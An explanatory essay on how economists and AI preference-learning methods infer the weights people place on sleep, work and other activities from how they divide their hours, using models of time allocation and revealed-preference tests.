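# Inferring How People Weigh Competing Values from How They Spend Limited Time

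## A short night's sleep and the three ways to explain it

Inferring values from time use means estimating how much a person cares about things such as health, achievement or company from how they divide their hours. A person might sleep six hours on a weekday, work ten (including the commute) and spend the other eight on everything else, including meals, children, housework, friends and television. Those three numbers could come from someone who cares more about work than about health, someone who keeps meaning to go to bed earlier but doesn't, or someone whose baby wakes at four. An observer who sees only the numbers may well conclude that the first explanation is correct.

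The day is short on sleep, but not extremely so. Bertoni, Meli and Rocco (2025), in *Rest Assured. The Effects of Sleep on Labor Productivity*, analyzed workday diaries from 12,398 full-time employees in the United States, who on average slept about 7.5 hours, worked and commuted for 9.2, and had 7.2 left for everything else. The example person sleeps an hour and a half less and uses about half of the extra time for work and half for the rest of life.

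### What might explain the six hours

The first explanation is that nothing has gone wrong. The person knows roughly what harm short sleep does, would rather have the extra time at work and with friends, and would defend that choice on calm reflection. The National Sleep Foundation (2026) reviewed 133 meta-analyses and reaffirmed its advice that adults under 65 sleep seven to nine hours, adding that needs vary from person to person. That advice is about sleep and health, so someone who also cares about other things can sleep less without making a mistake. The most anyone can usefully offer this person is accurate information, or a way to get the same things in less time, such as a shorter commute.

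Now suppose the person plans at noon to be in bed by eleven, but at eleven watches two more episodes. The next day they regret it and make the same plan again. Economists call this present bias, which means giving extra weight to whatever comes now, so that plans reverse when the moment arrives. Anything that makes the noon plan easier to keep at eleven at night helps. Giuntella, Saccardo and Sadoff (2025), in *Sleep*, gave students at the University of Pittsburgh bedtime reminders, morning feedback and $4.75 for each weeknight on which they slept at least seven hours. The students slept about 19 minutes longer and reported a similar drop in screen time, mostly around bedtime. We would expect this result if late-night screen use was replacing sleep the students would rather have had, though $4.75 a night might also tempt somebody with no present bias.

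Or the person may have had no seventh hour available for sleep. They may have a shift that starts at five, insomnia, or a baby who wakes them. The trade magazine Sleep Savvy reported that four in five parents in the poll behind the National Sleep Foundation's *Nearly Half of U.S. Children Don’t Get Enough Sleep* (2026) said their own sleep suffers when their child sleeps poorly. Bedtime reminders don't help these people, and a lecture on priorities is worse. They need a later shift, treatment, or someone else to take the four o'clock feed. Loosening a limit does add sleep. Giuntella and colleagues cite American estimates that moving sunrise or the start of classes an hour later adds between 6 and 36 minutes. Because only part of the hour goes to sleep, a limit may not fully explain a short night even when it restricts how long someone can sleep.

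Rowley, a past president of the American Academy of Sleep Medicine, told Michigan Public (2026) that some Americans work several jobs or shifts that cut into the night, while others are just "doomscrolling", reading bad news on their phones. Both can be true of the same person, since a nurse with an early shift may still stay up forty minutes looking at a phone.

Even very detailed data on behavior can fail to show which explanation is right. The National Sleep Foundation's *Two Views of the Night* (2026), produced with support from a mattress company, combined a survey of 1,034 adults with records from more than 227,000 users of beds with built-in sensors. The average user spent over an hour in bed before falling asleep, yet only 22% of survey respondents called falling asleep a frequent struggle. According to the report, that time may include reading and relaxing and need not mean difficulty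 falling asleep. The sensors cannot distinguish a person happily reading a novel from one scrolling against their better judgment or staring at the ceiling.

### How common short sleep is

Under-sleep, meaning less than the seven hours a night that sleep physicians recommend for adults, is common. *Short Sleep Duration and Sleep Difficulties Among Adults* (2026), a brief from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), puts it at 30.5% of American adults in 2024, compared with just under 30% in 2020. The 2024 figure is probably too low, because respondents give whole hours and round thirty minutes or more upwards. A person who sleeps six hours and forty minutes therefore answers "seven" and is not counted.

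In the same survey, 15.4% of adults had trouble falling asleep on most days or every day, and 18.1% had trouble staying asleep that often. These are shares of all adults, so we can't use them to work out what fraction of short sleepers has insomnia. But they are large enough that an observer who treats every short night as a choice will often be wrong.

Self-reports of sleep are also rough. In *Actigraphic estimates of sleep duration*, Baron, Landvatter and colleagues (2026) had 195 adults who reported sleeping seven hours or less wear a motion sensor on the wrist. Only 54% slept under seven hours by that measure. The volunteers, who wanted to sleep more, understated their sleep by 29 minutes on average. Most population studies have found that people overstate their sleep, in some cases by about an hour. We assume that the example person's six hours were measured accurately.

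Giuntella and colleagues put the share of Americans who want more sleep at about a third, close to the share who sleep too little. The primary care patients in *The Sleep Expectation–Reality Gap* reported sleeping 6.39 hours on average and considered 8.07 ideal. *Sleep Characteristics and Prevalence of Perceived Insufficient Sleep Across Age Groups* found that, of 2,091 adults in Japan, 11.8% called their sleep insufficient and another 45.6% called it somewhat insufficient.

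These answers do not prove that people sleep less than they really want to, because people can say they want more sleep without saying what they would give up to get it. Someone who fully endorses a six-hour night would presumably still accept a seventh hour if they had to give up nothing for it.

### Utility, weights and exchange rates

Economists use two terms for what the survey question leaves out. Utility is a single score for a way of spending the day. The score is higher for a day the person would choose over another. Marginal utility is how much the score rises with a little more of one thing, given how much of it the person already has. For most people, a seventh hour of sleep adds more utility than a tenth hour would.

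The score has to combine plural values, the several things a person cares about for their own sake, which can compete for the same hours. An observer who sees how someone spends an hour cannot tell from that alone which values it serves. An hour at work may serve achievement, pay the rent, or provide the only adult company of the day.

Revealed preference is the method of inferring what people prefer from what they choose among the options they had. If a person could have slept seven hours and worked nine, but instead slept six and worked ten, we infer that they preferred the latter. But if their shift was fixed at ten hours, they could not have worked nine, and the day reveals at most something about how they weigh sleep against other uses of their remaining time.

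An observer usually hopes to infer a set of weights, the numbers a model assigns to each value relative to the others. Weights are easy to confuse with exchange rates. An exchange rate, which economists call the marginal rate of substitution, is how much of one good a person would give up for a little more of another, given what they have now. A small calculation shows the difference.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a model attaches weights directly to activities. It multiplies the logarithm of the hours spent on each activity by that activity's weight, then adds up the results. Marginal utility is then the weight divided by the hours. If sleep and work both have a weight of 1, a person who sleeps six hours and works ten has a marginal utility of 1/6 for sleep and 1/10 for work. This person would give up about ten minutes of work for six more minutes of sleep. With eight hours of each, the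 same person would trade only minute for minute. The exchange rate falls from 10/6 minutes of work per minute of sleep to 1, even though the weights are the same.

Weights depend on units as well. In a model that adds up weighted hours, measuring sleep in minutes instead would divide its weight by sixty, even though nothing about the person had changed. A reader therefore needs to know both the formula and the units to interpret a weight of 1 on sleep.

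Each minute less of work frees a minute for sleep. In the logarithmic model, a person with equal weights who was free to make that trade would work less and sleep more than someone who sleeps six hours and works ten. If someone stays at six and ten, then either their weights are not equal, something prevents the trade, or they keep failing to make a trade they want. We can't tell from the hours alone which of these three explanations is right.

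### Decision weights and considered weights

Because of present bias, an observer must specify which weights they want to infer. Decision weights drive the choice at the moment the person makes it, and they include any bias. Considered weights are the ones the person would endorse when informed and not under temptation. At eleven at night, entertainment may have a large decision weight and a modest considered weight.

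Economists draw a similar distinction. In *How are preferences revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) separate revealed preferences, the tastes that would explain a person's actions, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. They list five conditions that make a gap between the two more likely: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices that set the present against the future. At least two of these apply at bedtime, since the next episode starts if the viewer does nothing, and the tiredness from watching it comes the next day. But adults have plenty of experience of going to bed, which is some reason to take a settled sleeping habit more seriously than a first choice of pension plan. Beshears and colleagues also discuss six ways to use behavior to learn about normative preferences without assuming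 that they match revealed preferences, including requiring people to make an active decision and looking at the choices of well-informed people.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives a more everyday example, in which a party host must decide whether to refill a bowl of potato chips after a guest has eaten nearly all of it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away, in which case a host who refills it because the guest ate so much will make things worse. Refilling a bowl of salad would probably be fine, so the host can't use one rule for all foods.

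Something similar happens with time spent online. Experiments at Twitter had shown that its ranking algorithm, which predicts what users will engage with, kept people on the site longer than a feed in order of posting. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked 806 users about tweets from both feeds and found that users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm had picked. Survey answers aren't necessarily considered judgments either, but the gap between time spent and stated preference shows that people can spend more time on something without wanting it more. The hours in a six-hour night may likewise reflect the person's considered weights or only their decision weights. If a hidden limit largely determined the hours, they may reflect neither.

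The same question arises for AI systems that learn what people want from what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a reward function, a numerical statement of goals, from observed behavior. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's version, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), assumes that the behavior is optimal. Owain Evans objected in the project summary for the Future of Life Institute's *Inferring Human Values* that this assumption is typically false, because people procrastinate and act on impulse. An algorithm that kept it would conclude that two late episodes are worth more to the example person than the sleep they displaced. Developers still use such methods. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, review their use in training language models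 on human data, and *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) describes an assistant for personal devices that must infer how strongly each user weights several kinds of preference. Behavior certainly carries information. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, gave an AI model either 13 of a person's past choices between lotteries or that person's own written instructions. The model predicted 74% of the person's later choices from the past choices and 71% from the instructions. But because accuracy was measured against later choices, the result concerns decision weights. Ellis and Huang note that where present bias makes choices and statements differ, a person's true preferences may be unclear.

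"Limited time" can also mean two different things. The person in the example has limited hours to spend, because sleep, work and everything else must fit into 24. A person can instead have limited time to decide, as when a manager phones about an extra shift and wants an answer before hanging up. Such hurry can affect what people choose, but it is a separate problem, because someone could deliberate for a month about how to arrange their days and still have only 24 hours in each. Someone who sleeps six hours a night for months has plenty of time to reconsider, so haste alone is unlikely to explain the short nights.

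## How values and limits produce a division of the day

To infer what a person values from the fact that they sleep six hours a night, an observer first needs a model that predicts how someone with given values and limits will divide the day. Economists have built such models since the 1960s. The simplest one reproduces the example person's day exactly but badly overstates how much sleep people lose when they work longer.

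### Time and goods as ingredients

Becker (1965), in *A Theory of the Allocation of Time*, counts the time a play or a meal takes as part of its cost, whereas economists had previously counted only the market price. In his model, households combine goods with time to produce what he calls commodities, and people value these rather than the goods directly. Seeing a play takes actors, a theatre and the playgoer's evening. Sleeping takes a bed, a house and time.

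A household faces two limits. It can spend only what it earns plus any other income, and its hours of work and everything else must add up to the hours available. Becker merged the two. An hour taken from some other activity can become an hour of paid work, so with a constant wage both limits fit in one line of money:

spending on goods + wage × hours not worked = wage × 24 + other income

The right-hand side is "full income", roughly what the person would have if they worked every hour of the day. The full price of an activity is the cost of the goods it uses plus its time valued at the wage. If the wage is $20 an hour and an hour of sleep uses a dollar's worth of bed and heating, that hour costs $21. A ninety-minute restaurant dinner with a $60 bill costs $90. If the wage doubles, the hour of sleep costs $41 and the dinner $120. Sleep has almost doubled in price while the dinner has gone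 up by a third, so a higher wage gives people a reason to move from activities that mostly use time to ones that mostly use goods. It also makes them richer, which may have the opposite effect.

The merger depends on the person being able to sell the hour. A nurse on a fixed shift who gets up an hour earlier doesn't earn an hour's extra pay, so an observer can learn little from the wage about what that hour is worth to the nurse.

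### Minimum times and the shadow price of an hour

Allan DeSerpa added another kind of limit in 1971. Jara-Díaz's *On the Goods-Activities Technical Relations in the Time Allocation Theory* describes a model in which each activity has a minimum duration that depends on the goods it uses. A soccer game takes ninety minutes even if the players would rather stop after sixty. DeSerpa defined leisure as the activities on which people spend more than the minimum time.

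In the best possible day under these limits, the last minute of every freely chosen activity adds the same utility. If the last minute of reading added more than the last minute of sleep, the person could improve the day by moving a minute from sleep to reading. This common value, usually written μ, is how much utility one more minute in the day would add. It is called the shadow price of time because extra minutes have no market price.

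An activity stuck at its minimum is different. The person would like to take a minute out of it and can't, so its last minute may be worth less than μ. Writing κ for the shortfall gives a condition that covers both cases:

marginal utility of an activity = μ − κ, where κ is zero if the activity runs longer than its minimum

DeSerpa expressed these quantities in money by dividing them by the marginal utility of income. The first becomes the value of time as a resource, and the second becomes the value of saving time in that activity. Suppose a commuter's free time is worth $15 an hour, and they get $5 an hour of enjoyment from reading on the train. They would pay $10 for a train that was an hour faster. For someone who can choose their hours of work, the value of time as a resource equals the wage plus the value of the last hour of work as an experience, which may well be negative.

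Jara-Díaz adds the qualification that if an activity requires a minimum amount of goods as well as time, an hour of it must be worth enough to justify both. The last hour of skiing therefore has to be worth more than the last hour of sleep, because skiing requires a lift pass. The corresponding difference between sleep and watching television at home is presumably small.

The shadow price can change from day to day. In the 1985 American time diaries used in Dhadwal's *The Demand for Sleep* (2004), people slept about 8.6 hours on Sundays, including naps, and between 7.5 and 7.7 hours on weekdays. An hour is scarcer on a workday, so the model predicts more sleep on Sundays, although some of the extra sleep may be people catching up.

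### The example day in numbers

To get actual hours out of the condition, the model needs a formula for utility. The one from the previous section will do:

utility = a_s ln(sleep) + a_w ln(work) + a_o ln(other)

Here the three weights add up to 1 and the hours add up to 24. Goods are no longer included, so only hours count. Zeckhauser defends a view of this kind in *Time as the Ultimate Source of Utility*, arguing that how people spend their time is the only ultimate source of utility, and calls the position extreme.

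The formula can still account for money. If someone works only for what the pay buys and has no other income, the amount they can buy is the wage times the hours worked. Its logarithm is ln(wage) + ln(work). Because ln(wage) is a constant, it doesn't affect the best division of the day, so a_w can stand for the weight on everything the pay buys. If the person also enjoys the job, a_w includes that too.

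As before, marginal utility is the weight divided by the hours. Setting it equal to μ for all three activities gives:

sleep = a_s / μ, work = a_w / μ, other = a_o / μ

The hours add up to 24 and the weights to 1, so μ must be 1/24, and each activity gets a share of the day equal to its weight. Weights of 0.25, 0.417 and 0.333 produce 6 hours of sleep, 10 of work and 8 of everything else. The last hour of each is worth about 0.042 units of utility, so a person with these weights who is free to choose has no reason to move time from one activity to another.

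If an employer now fixes work at 12 hours, the person divides the other 12 between sleep and other time in the ratio of their weights, 3 to 4. Sleep falls to 5.14 hours and other time to 6.86. The two extra hours of work reduce sleep by 51 minutes, or about 26 minutes per hour. Sleep and other time still have the same marginal utility, now 0.049 per hour, but the marginal utility of work is only 0.035. The difference, 0.014, is DeSerpa's κ for work, and it means this person would prefer a shorter shift. Anyone who assumed that they had chosen all 24 hours freely would conclude that they put a weight of 0.5 on work and 0.214 on sleep, even though their weights haven't changed.

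The 26-minute prediction doesn't depend on who chose the longer hours. If the person worked longer because they had come to care more about work, and still cared about sleep and other time in the same ratio, those two would shrink in the same proportions as before.

### How much sleep an hour of work costs

In *Sleep and the Allocation of Time*, Biddle and Hamermesh (1989) set out to show that sleep responds to economic conditions, when most economists treated it as a biological constant. In their working paper, each additional hour of paid work reduced sleep by roughly 10 minutes and waking time outside work by 50. Later writers often give the lost sleep as 13 minutes, for example in a column on the returns to sleep reposted in Naked Capitalism's *Sleeping Our Way to Being Productive*.

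Both numbers are in the research. According to Dhadwal, who reproduces the main results of the published version, Biddle and Hamermesh used three data sets. The first was a study of 12 countries from the 1960s. The second covered a week in the lives of 1,519 American households in 1975–76. Its estimate is about 10 minutes if sleep means night sleep alone, 12 with naps and rest, and 13 with a category called miscellaneous personal activities, which included sex and other activities people preferred not to record. The 13 minutes that people quote comes from the third data set, which followed some of the same Americans from 1975 to 1981.

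Following the same people over time matters because comparing different people can mislead. Dhadwal imagines three men, Albert, Bob and Charlie, who need eight, seven and six hours of sleep and spend half their waking time at work. Charlie works the most and sleeps the least, but his work isn't the reason he sleeps less. Biddle and Hamermesh called such people "innately sleepless workaholics". If each person's need for sleep stays constant, it can't affect an estimate based only on changes within each person. Their estimate didn't shrink when they looked only at these changes, so sleepless workaholics probably don't explain the result. Changes in how much people sleep could still cause changes in how much they work.

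Recessions offer another check, because they cut work hours for reasons that have little to do with how much sleep people need. Aguiar, Hurst and Karabarbounis (2013), in *Time Use during the Great Recession*, found that Americans spent roughly half of their lost work hours on leisure, mostly sleep and television. Blackman (2011), in *The bulk of foregone market work time during the recent recession*, lists sleep as taking up 20% of the lost hours. Hamermesh and Pfann (2022), in *The Variability and Volatility of Sleep*, used nearly 72,000 daily diaries from the Netherlands and found that about 12% of paid work time is taken from sleep.

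| Source of the figure | Minutes of sleep per hour of work |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic formula, example person | 26 |
| 12 countries, 1960s (Dhadwal, reporting Biddle and Hamermesh) | 7 |
| United States, 1975–76, three definitions of sleep (same) | 10, 12 or 13 |
| The same Americans in 1975 and 1981 (same) | 13 |
| United States, 1985 (Dhadwal) | 9 to 10 |
| Netherlands, 1975–2005 (Hamermesh and Pfann) | 7 |
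| United States, recession (Blackman) | 12 |

None of these estimates comes close to 26 minutes, and the example person's unusual day doesn't explain the gap. The average respondent in the 1975–76 data slept or napped for 3,383 minutes a week and worked for 2,122. The logarithmic formula predicts that time for extra work comes from sleep and other activities in proportion to their length, so this respondent would also lose just under 26 minutes of sleep for each extra hour of work. Errors in the diaries could have lowered the estimates somewhat, but they would have to be very large to account for half of the gap.

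The formula goes wrong because it treats all activities as equally easy to compress. Cutting an activity by 10% raises its marginal utility by the same percentage whichever activity it is, so it is best to cut sleep and other time in equal proportion. People don't do that. If the example person gave up 10 minutes of sleep and 50 minutes of other time for another hour of work, sleep would shrink by about 3% and other time by about 10%. For the last minutes of each to remain equally valuable, a 3% cut in sleep must raise the value of its last minute as much as a 10% cut does for other time, which is plausible.

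Having a job can also change the mix of other activities, regardless of the hours worked. In *The Time and Timing Costs of Market Work*, Hamermesh and Donald (2007) used American diaries from 2003 and 2004 to test whether more paid work leaves that mix unchanged, as the logarithmic formula implies. Their estimates suggest that working has fixed time costs, meaning time that a job takes up however long the shift is.

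### Adding floors

A simple repair is to give each activity a floor, the least time it can take whatever the person prefers, and apply the logarithms only to the hours above it:

utility = sum of a_i ln(t_i − floor_i)

Setting the marginal utilities equal works as before, except that the person now divides up the slack, the hours left once all floors are met, instead of the whole day:

t_i = floor_i + a_i × slack

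Economists call this the Stone–Geary form and have long used it for household budgets, where rent and basic food take the place of sleep and commuting. It differs slightly from DeSerpa's model, in which an activity can get exactly its minimum time. Here every activity with a positive weight gets at least a little more than its minimum, because the first minutes above it are extremely valuable.

Suppose the floors are 5 hours for sleep, 8 for work and 3 for everything else, which leaves 8 hours of slack. Weights of 0.125 on sleep, 0.25 on work and 0.625 on other time produce the familiar 6 hours of sleep, 10 of work and 8 of other time. If the employer fixes work at 12 hours, 4 hours remain above the floors for sleep and other time, and sleep gets a sixth of them. Sleep falls to 5 hours 40 minutes, a loss of 10 minutes per extra hour of work, which agrees with the working paper.

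The two formulas diverge further as the day gets tighter. With 14 hours of work, the logarithmic formula gives 4 hours 17 minutes of sleep without floors and 5 hours 20 minutes with them. With 16 hours of work, the floors take up all the remaining time, so the person sleeps five hours and has three for everything else, whatever their weights.

These floors are convenient numbers that give the right answer, not measurements. Floors of 5.5 hours for both sleep and other time would give the same 10 minutes, but the weight on sleep would then be 0.1. In the formula without floors, it was 0.25 for the same six-hour night, so recovering weights from hours will take more than one day's diary.

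### Wages and sleep

If a person's only income is pay, the logarithmic formula implies that the wage has no effect on sleep. A higher wage makes an hour of sleep cost more in lost pay (the substitution effect), but it also gives the person more income to spend on time off (the income effect), and the two effects cancel exactly.

*Sleep and the Allocation of Time* (Biddle and Hamermesh, 1990) found that higher wages reduced men's sleep and increased their waking time outside work by an equal amount, so their total working time stayed about the same. The effect on women's sleep was negative but very small, although an earlier working paper version had called it quite large. Dhadwal repeated the analysis with the 1985 diaries and found no evidence that higher wages reduce sleep, but the test was weak because each person recorded only one day and household income was recorded in four broad brackets.

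More recent data from many countries do show a gap in sleep between income groups. Jara, Pérez and Wagner (abstract in New Savanna's *Hours of sleep vary inversely with income*, 2025) found that full-time male workers in the top quarter of incomes sleep around half an hour less per day than those in the bottom quarter. They estimate an income elasticity of about −0.04, meaning that 1% more income goes with 0.04% less sleep. At that rate, someone who sleeps eight hours would sleep about 13 minutes less if their income were doubled. Better-paid people also appear to spend more time on social outings and the internet.

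Becker's full prices could explain why high earners sleep less. An evening out uses more goods than an evening asleep, so it becomes relatively cheaper as wages rise. If so, high earners give up sleep partly for a better social life, and an observer who attributed their short nights to ambition would infer the wrong value. But income may not be the cause. Dhadwal suggests that people who need less sleep can study more and may get better-paid jobs as a result.

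### When sleep pays for itself

So far sleep has been a pure cost to anyone who wants to earn more. Becker already doubted this. The list of "productive consumption" in the 1965 paper, meaning activities that people value and that also contribute to their earnings, included a considerable amount of sleep. Biddle and Hamermesh built the idea into their model by letting the hourly wage rise with sleep. The price of an hour's sleep is then:

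wage − (rise in the wage from one more hour of sleep) × hours worked

Over five working days, the example person works 50 hours and sleeps 30, if we ignore that the ten-hour workday includes the commute. At $30 an hour, swapping an hour of work for an hour of sleep gives up $30 in pay. If the extra sleep raises hourly pay by 1%, or 30 cents, the person earns back about $15 over the remaining 49 hours of work, so the swap costs only about $15. If it raises hourly pay by 2%, the swap costs almost nothing.

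Economists have used sunsets to estimate the return to sleep. When the sun sets later, people go to bed later but start work and school at the same time, so they sleep less. Gibson and Shrader (2018), in *Time Use and Labor Productivity*, applied this to American time diaries. They found that one more hour of sleep a week across a whole location raised earnings by 1.1% in the short run, based on seasonal changes, and by 5% in the long run, based on differences between places. Costa-Font, Fleche and Pagan (2024), in *The labour market returns to sleep*, followed the same Germans over several years and found that an extra hour raised weekly earnings by 3.4%. The working paper version, *The Labour Market Returns to Sleep* (2022), also found that full-time workers worked 0.8% fewer hours, so hourly pay must have risen by roughly 4%, about twice what the example person would need to break even.

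A return like this changes what the weight on sleep means. Suppose hourly pay is proportional to sleep raised to some power θ. The logarithm of total pay then contains θ ln(sleep) as well as ln(work), so sleep enters the utility formula twice. The weight of 0.25 that an observer infers from the six-hour night is the weight on sleep for its own sake plus θ × 0.417. In the example, if one more hour of sleep raises hourly pay by 1%, θ is 0.3 and half of the 0.25 reflects the wish to earn. If it raises hourly pay by 2%, all of the 0.25 does. At 4%, the weight on sleep for its own sake would have to be negative, meaning the person dislikes sleeping and does it only for the money.

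That is hard to believe of many people, so either the estimates are too high for an individual or people don't weigh sleep against pay the way the model assumes. There are good reasons to doubt the estimates. In an earlier draft, *Time Use and Productivity* (2015), Gibson and Shrader warn that their estimates come from whole locations and may include workers making each other more productive, in which case someone who slept longer while others didn't would get only part of the gain. In the German data, a sunset one hour later cut sleep by 5 to 7 minutes a week, so estimating the effect of a full hour of sleep means scaling up the result about tenfold, including any other effects of late sunsets on pay. A randomized trial in India that lengthened sleep found no gain in productivity.

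Bertoni and colleagues raise a more basic objection. Because the day has a fixed length, an extra hour of sleep must replace an hour of something else, so the data can only show the effect of sleep compared with the activity it replaced. If long working hours wear people out, someone who sleeps more by working less may become more productive even if the sleep contributes nothing. They therefore compared full-time American employees who worked the same number of hours and had the same earnings about a year before. Among these employees, sleeping more and spending less time on other non-work activities made no meaningful difference to earnings. So the example person would probably not earn more by replacing the second late episode with sleep, but they might by replacing the last hour at the office.

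The other possibility is that the return is real and people don't notice it. Gibson and Shrader's draft describes a 2003 laboratory study by Van Dongen and colleagues, which kept volunteers on four, six or eight hours of sleep a night for two weeks. After one week, the six-hour group did as badly on the tests as people who had missed a whole night of sleep. Their scores kept falling, but their own ratings of how they were doing stopped falling after a few days. Someone who has slept six hours a night for months may believe that it doesn't affect their work, and would then underestimate the value of sleep when choosing how long to sleep.

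## Working back from hours to weights

Suppose the example person knows what they want and what their limits are, and picks the best day available. An observer who sees six hours of sleep, ten of work and eight of everything else can then run the model backwards and ask which weights would have produced that day. People with a present bias break the assumption that they pick the best day, and their hours can look exactly the same.

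### Inverting the example day

In the logarithmic formula without floors, each activity's share of the day equals its weight, so the observer only has to divide by 24. With floors, the observer subtracts each floor from the hours and divides by the slack:

a_i = (t_i − floor_i) / slack

The answer depends heavily on the floors. Each row of this table reproduces the example day to the minute.

| Floors for sleep, work, other (hours) | Slack (hours) | Weight on sleep | Weight on work | Weight on other |
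|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 24 | 0.25 | 0.417 | 0.333 |
| 5, 8, 3 | 8 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| 5, 9, 7 | 3 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 2, 6, 4 | 12 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Even the answer to what matters most to this person depends on the row. Work has the largest weight in the first row, everything else has it in the second, and the last two rows each have a three-way tie.

But every row gives the same exchange rates. The last minute of sleep is worth as much as the last minute of work or of other time, so the person would trade them only one for one. The same holds for any smooth formula, as long as the person was free to move minutes between activities in both directions.

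One day reveals a point at which all the exchange rates equal one. That rules out equal weights in the formula without floors, for example. But one day doesn't show how fast the exchange rates change as the person moves away from that point, which an observer needs to know to predict what a longer shift would do. The formula supplies that information, which is why the weights change whenever the formula does.

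### When the day is tight

With floors of 5, 9 and 7 hours, only 3 hours are left to choose with, and the observer infers everything from how the person divides those 3. A small mistake about a floor then matters a lot. Differentiating the expression for the sleep weight gives the size of the error:

error in a_s per hour of error in the sleep floor = (1 − a_s) / slack

For a weight of one third and 3 hours of slack, the inferred weight changes by 0.22 per hour of error in the floor, so a 10-minute error changes it by about 0.04. With 12 hours of slack, as in the last row of the table, the same error changes it by about 0.01. If the observer sets the floor too high, the weight comes out too low, because more of the sleep looks unavoidable.

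Errors in the reported hours similarly distort the inferred weights. Short sleepers in one of the studies above understated their sleep by 29 minutes on average. If the person in the example did the same and reported those minutes as other time, the inferred weight on sleep would fall from 0.33 to 0.17 with 3 hours of slack. In the formula without floors, it would fall only from 0.25 to 0.23.

A tight day is still of some use as evidence, because scarcity forces people to choose what to give up first. Someone on holiday may sleep nine hours, read, swim and still have time to spare. They could stay in bed another hour without giving up anything they want, so their hours show where each activity stops being pleasant, not which one they would drop first. The logarithmic formula hides this difference because it assumes that more time for any activity is always worth something.

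Even if time always has some value, misallocating it matters less when a person has more slack. With 3 hours of slack, wrongly shifting ten minutes from sleep to other time is as bad for the example person as losing 1.7 minutes from the day. With 12 hours of slack, it is as bad as losing 0.4 minutes. A person with the tighter day therefore has about four times as much reason to get those ten minutes right.

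That helps, but not enough to make up for the lost precision. Suppose people tolerate any error that loses them less than a minute. The person with the tight day might then be off by about 8 minutes, which would shift the inferred weight on sleep by 0.04. The other person might be off by about 15 minutes, which would shift it by 0.02. The best evidence would probably come from a day in which every hour has a competing use and the observer knows the floors from another source, such as a shift rota or a train timetable.

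### What a second day adds

Suppose the employer now imposes the 12-hour shift from earlier and the person's sleep falls to 5 hours 40 minutes. A sixth of the two extra hours of work came out of sleep, so in the formula with floors, the weights on sleep and other time must be in the ratio 1 to 5.

This rules out most of the table. Without floors, sleep would have lost 26 minutes per hour of extra work, and with floors of 5, 9 and 7 it would have lost 30. The row with floors of 5, 8 and 3 still fits, as does the earlier variant with floors of 5.5 hours for both sleep and other time. Those two predict the same amount of sleep for every fixed shift up to 13 hours, so a year of ordinary diaries wouldn't show which is right. An observer needs to know that to infer the weight, though not to predict sleep on these shifts.

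This assumes that the person weighs sleep against other time the same way on both days. A 12-hour hospital shift during an epidemic might change that weighting as well as the number of hours available.

### A test that needs no formula

Economists can ask a more modest question without choosing a formula, namely whether these choices could have come from one stable set of preferences. Suppose that in June a person has nine hours a day to divide between sleep and friends, who live next door. By September the friends have moved, so each hour with them also takes an hour of travel, but a shorter commute has raised the total to eleven hours.

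| | Sleep | Time with friends | Hours this would take in June | Hours this would take in September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June choice | 8 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| September choice | 6 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 11 |

In June the person could have had September's combination with half an hour to spare, so they must have liked June's better. In September they could have had June's with an hour to spare, so they must have liked September's better. Stable preferences can't explain both choices if more sleep and more time with friends are always better. If they had slept nine hours in September and seen their friends for one, there would be no contradiction, because that combination would have taken ten hours in June, more than they had.

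The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) extends this check to any number of days. Whenever a chain of choices leads from one day to another, each made when the next was affordable, the first combination must not have been affordable on the last day with something to spare. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that passing such a check is enough. As Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, state the theorem, choices satisfy GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function explains them all. That is also exactly when there is a score U for each day and a positive number λ for each day such that, for every pair of days i and j:

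U_i ≤ U_j + λ_j × (cost of day i's choice on day j − cost of day j's choice on day j)

Here costs are in hours, and λ can be read as the shadow price of time on that day. In the example, June's score would have to be lower than September's by at least September's λ, and September's score would have to be lower than June's by at least half of June's λ. Since both λs are positive, each score would have to be lower than the other, which is impossible. With more days, a computer can check all the inequalities at once by linear programming.

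If the inequalities have a solution, they usually have many. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, shows how each solution yields a utility function that fits the data, and points out that any increasing transformation of a fitting function fits too. An observer can use this to partially rank possible days and work out which choices on a new day would be consistent with the old ones, but can't determine how much weight the person gives to sleep.

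Passing the test can also mean very little. Someone who picked a combination at random from each of the two budgets above would pass 86% of the time. In a two-budget illustration by Crawford and Tian, about 82% of possible choices pass with two goods and 95% with three. They prove that under fairly general conditions the share that fails shrinks exponentially as the number of goods grows. A diary that splits "everything else" into meals, housework, children and television gives a fuller picture of a life but makes inconsistency harder to detect from the same number of days.

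### Where different prices come from

The example depended on the friends moving house. Without travel, a minute of any activity uses one minute of the day, so a person's free days all have the same budget. Famulari (2006) notes in *Household Labor Supply and Taxes* that different choices from the same budget never violate GARP. Someone who sleeps five hours on Monday and nine on Tuesday therefore passes the test.

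Longer shifts can't test whether a person's choices are consistent. They leave fewer free hours but don't change how much of one activity the person must give up to get more of another. Whatever filled the longer free time can't fit into the shorter one, so the two choices can't contradict each other. Changes in fixed duties help narrow down a formula, as with the 12-hour shift, but a test of consistency needs the trade-off between activities to change, which in practice means a change in wages or travel times.

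Real budgets are more complicated than a fixed number of hours at constant prices. Taxes make the reward for an extra hour of work depend on how many hours someone already works, and many people run out of money before they run out of time. Krishnamurthy presents a version of Afriat's theorem that covers such cases, crediting it to Forges and Minelli (2009). In this version, the budget can be described by any continuous function that increases with each activity and equals zero when the budget is used up. If there are several limits, the observer uses the largest of their functions. For a person with 24 hours and $100, that is the larger of hours used minus 24 and dollars spent minus 100, once the two are on comparable scales.

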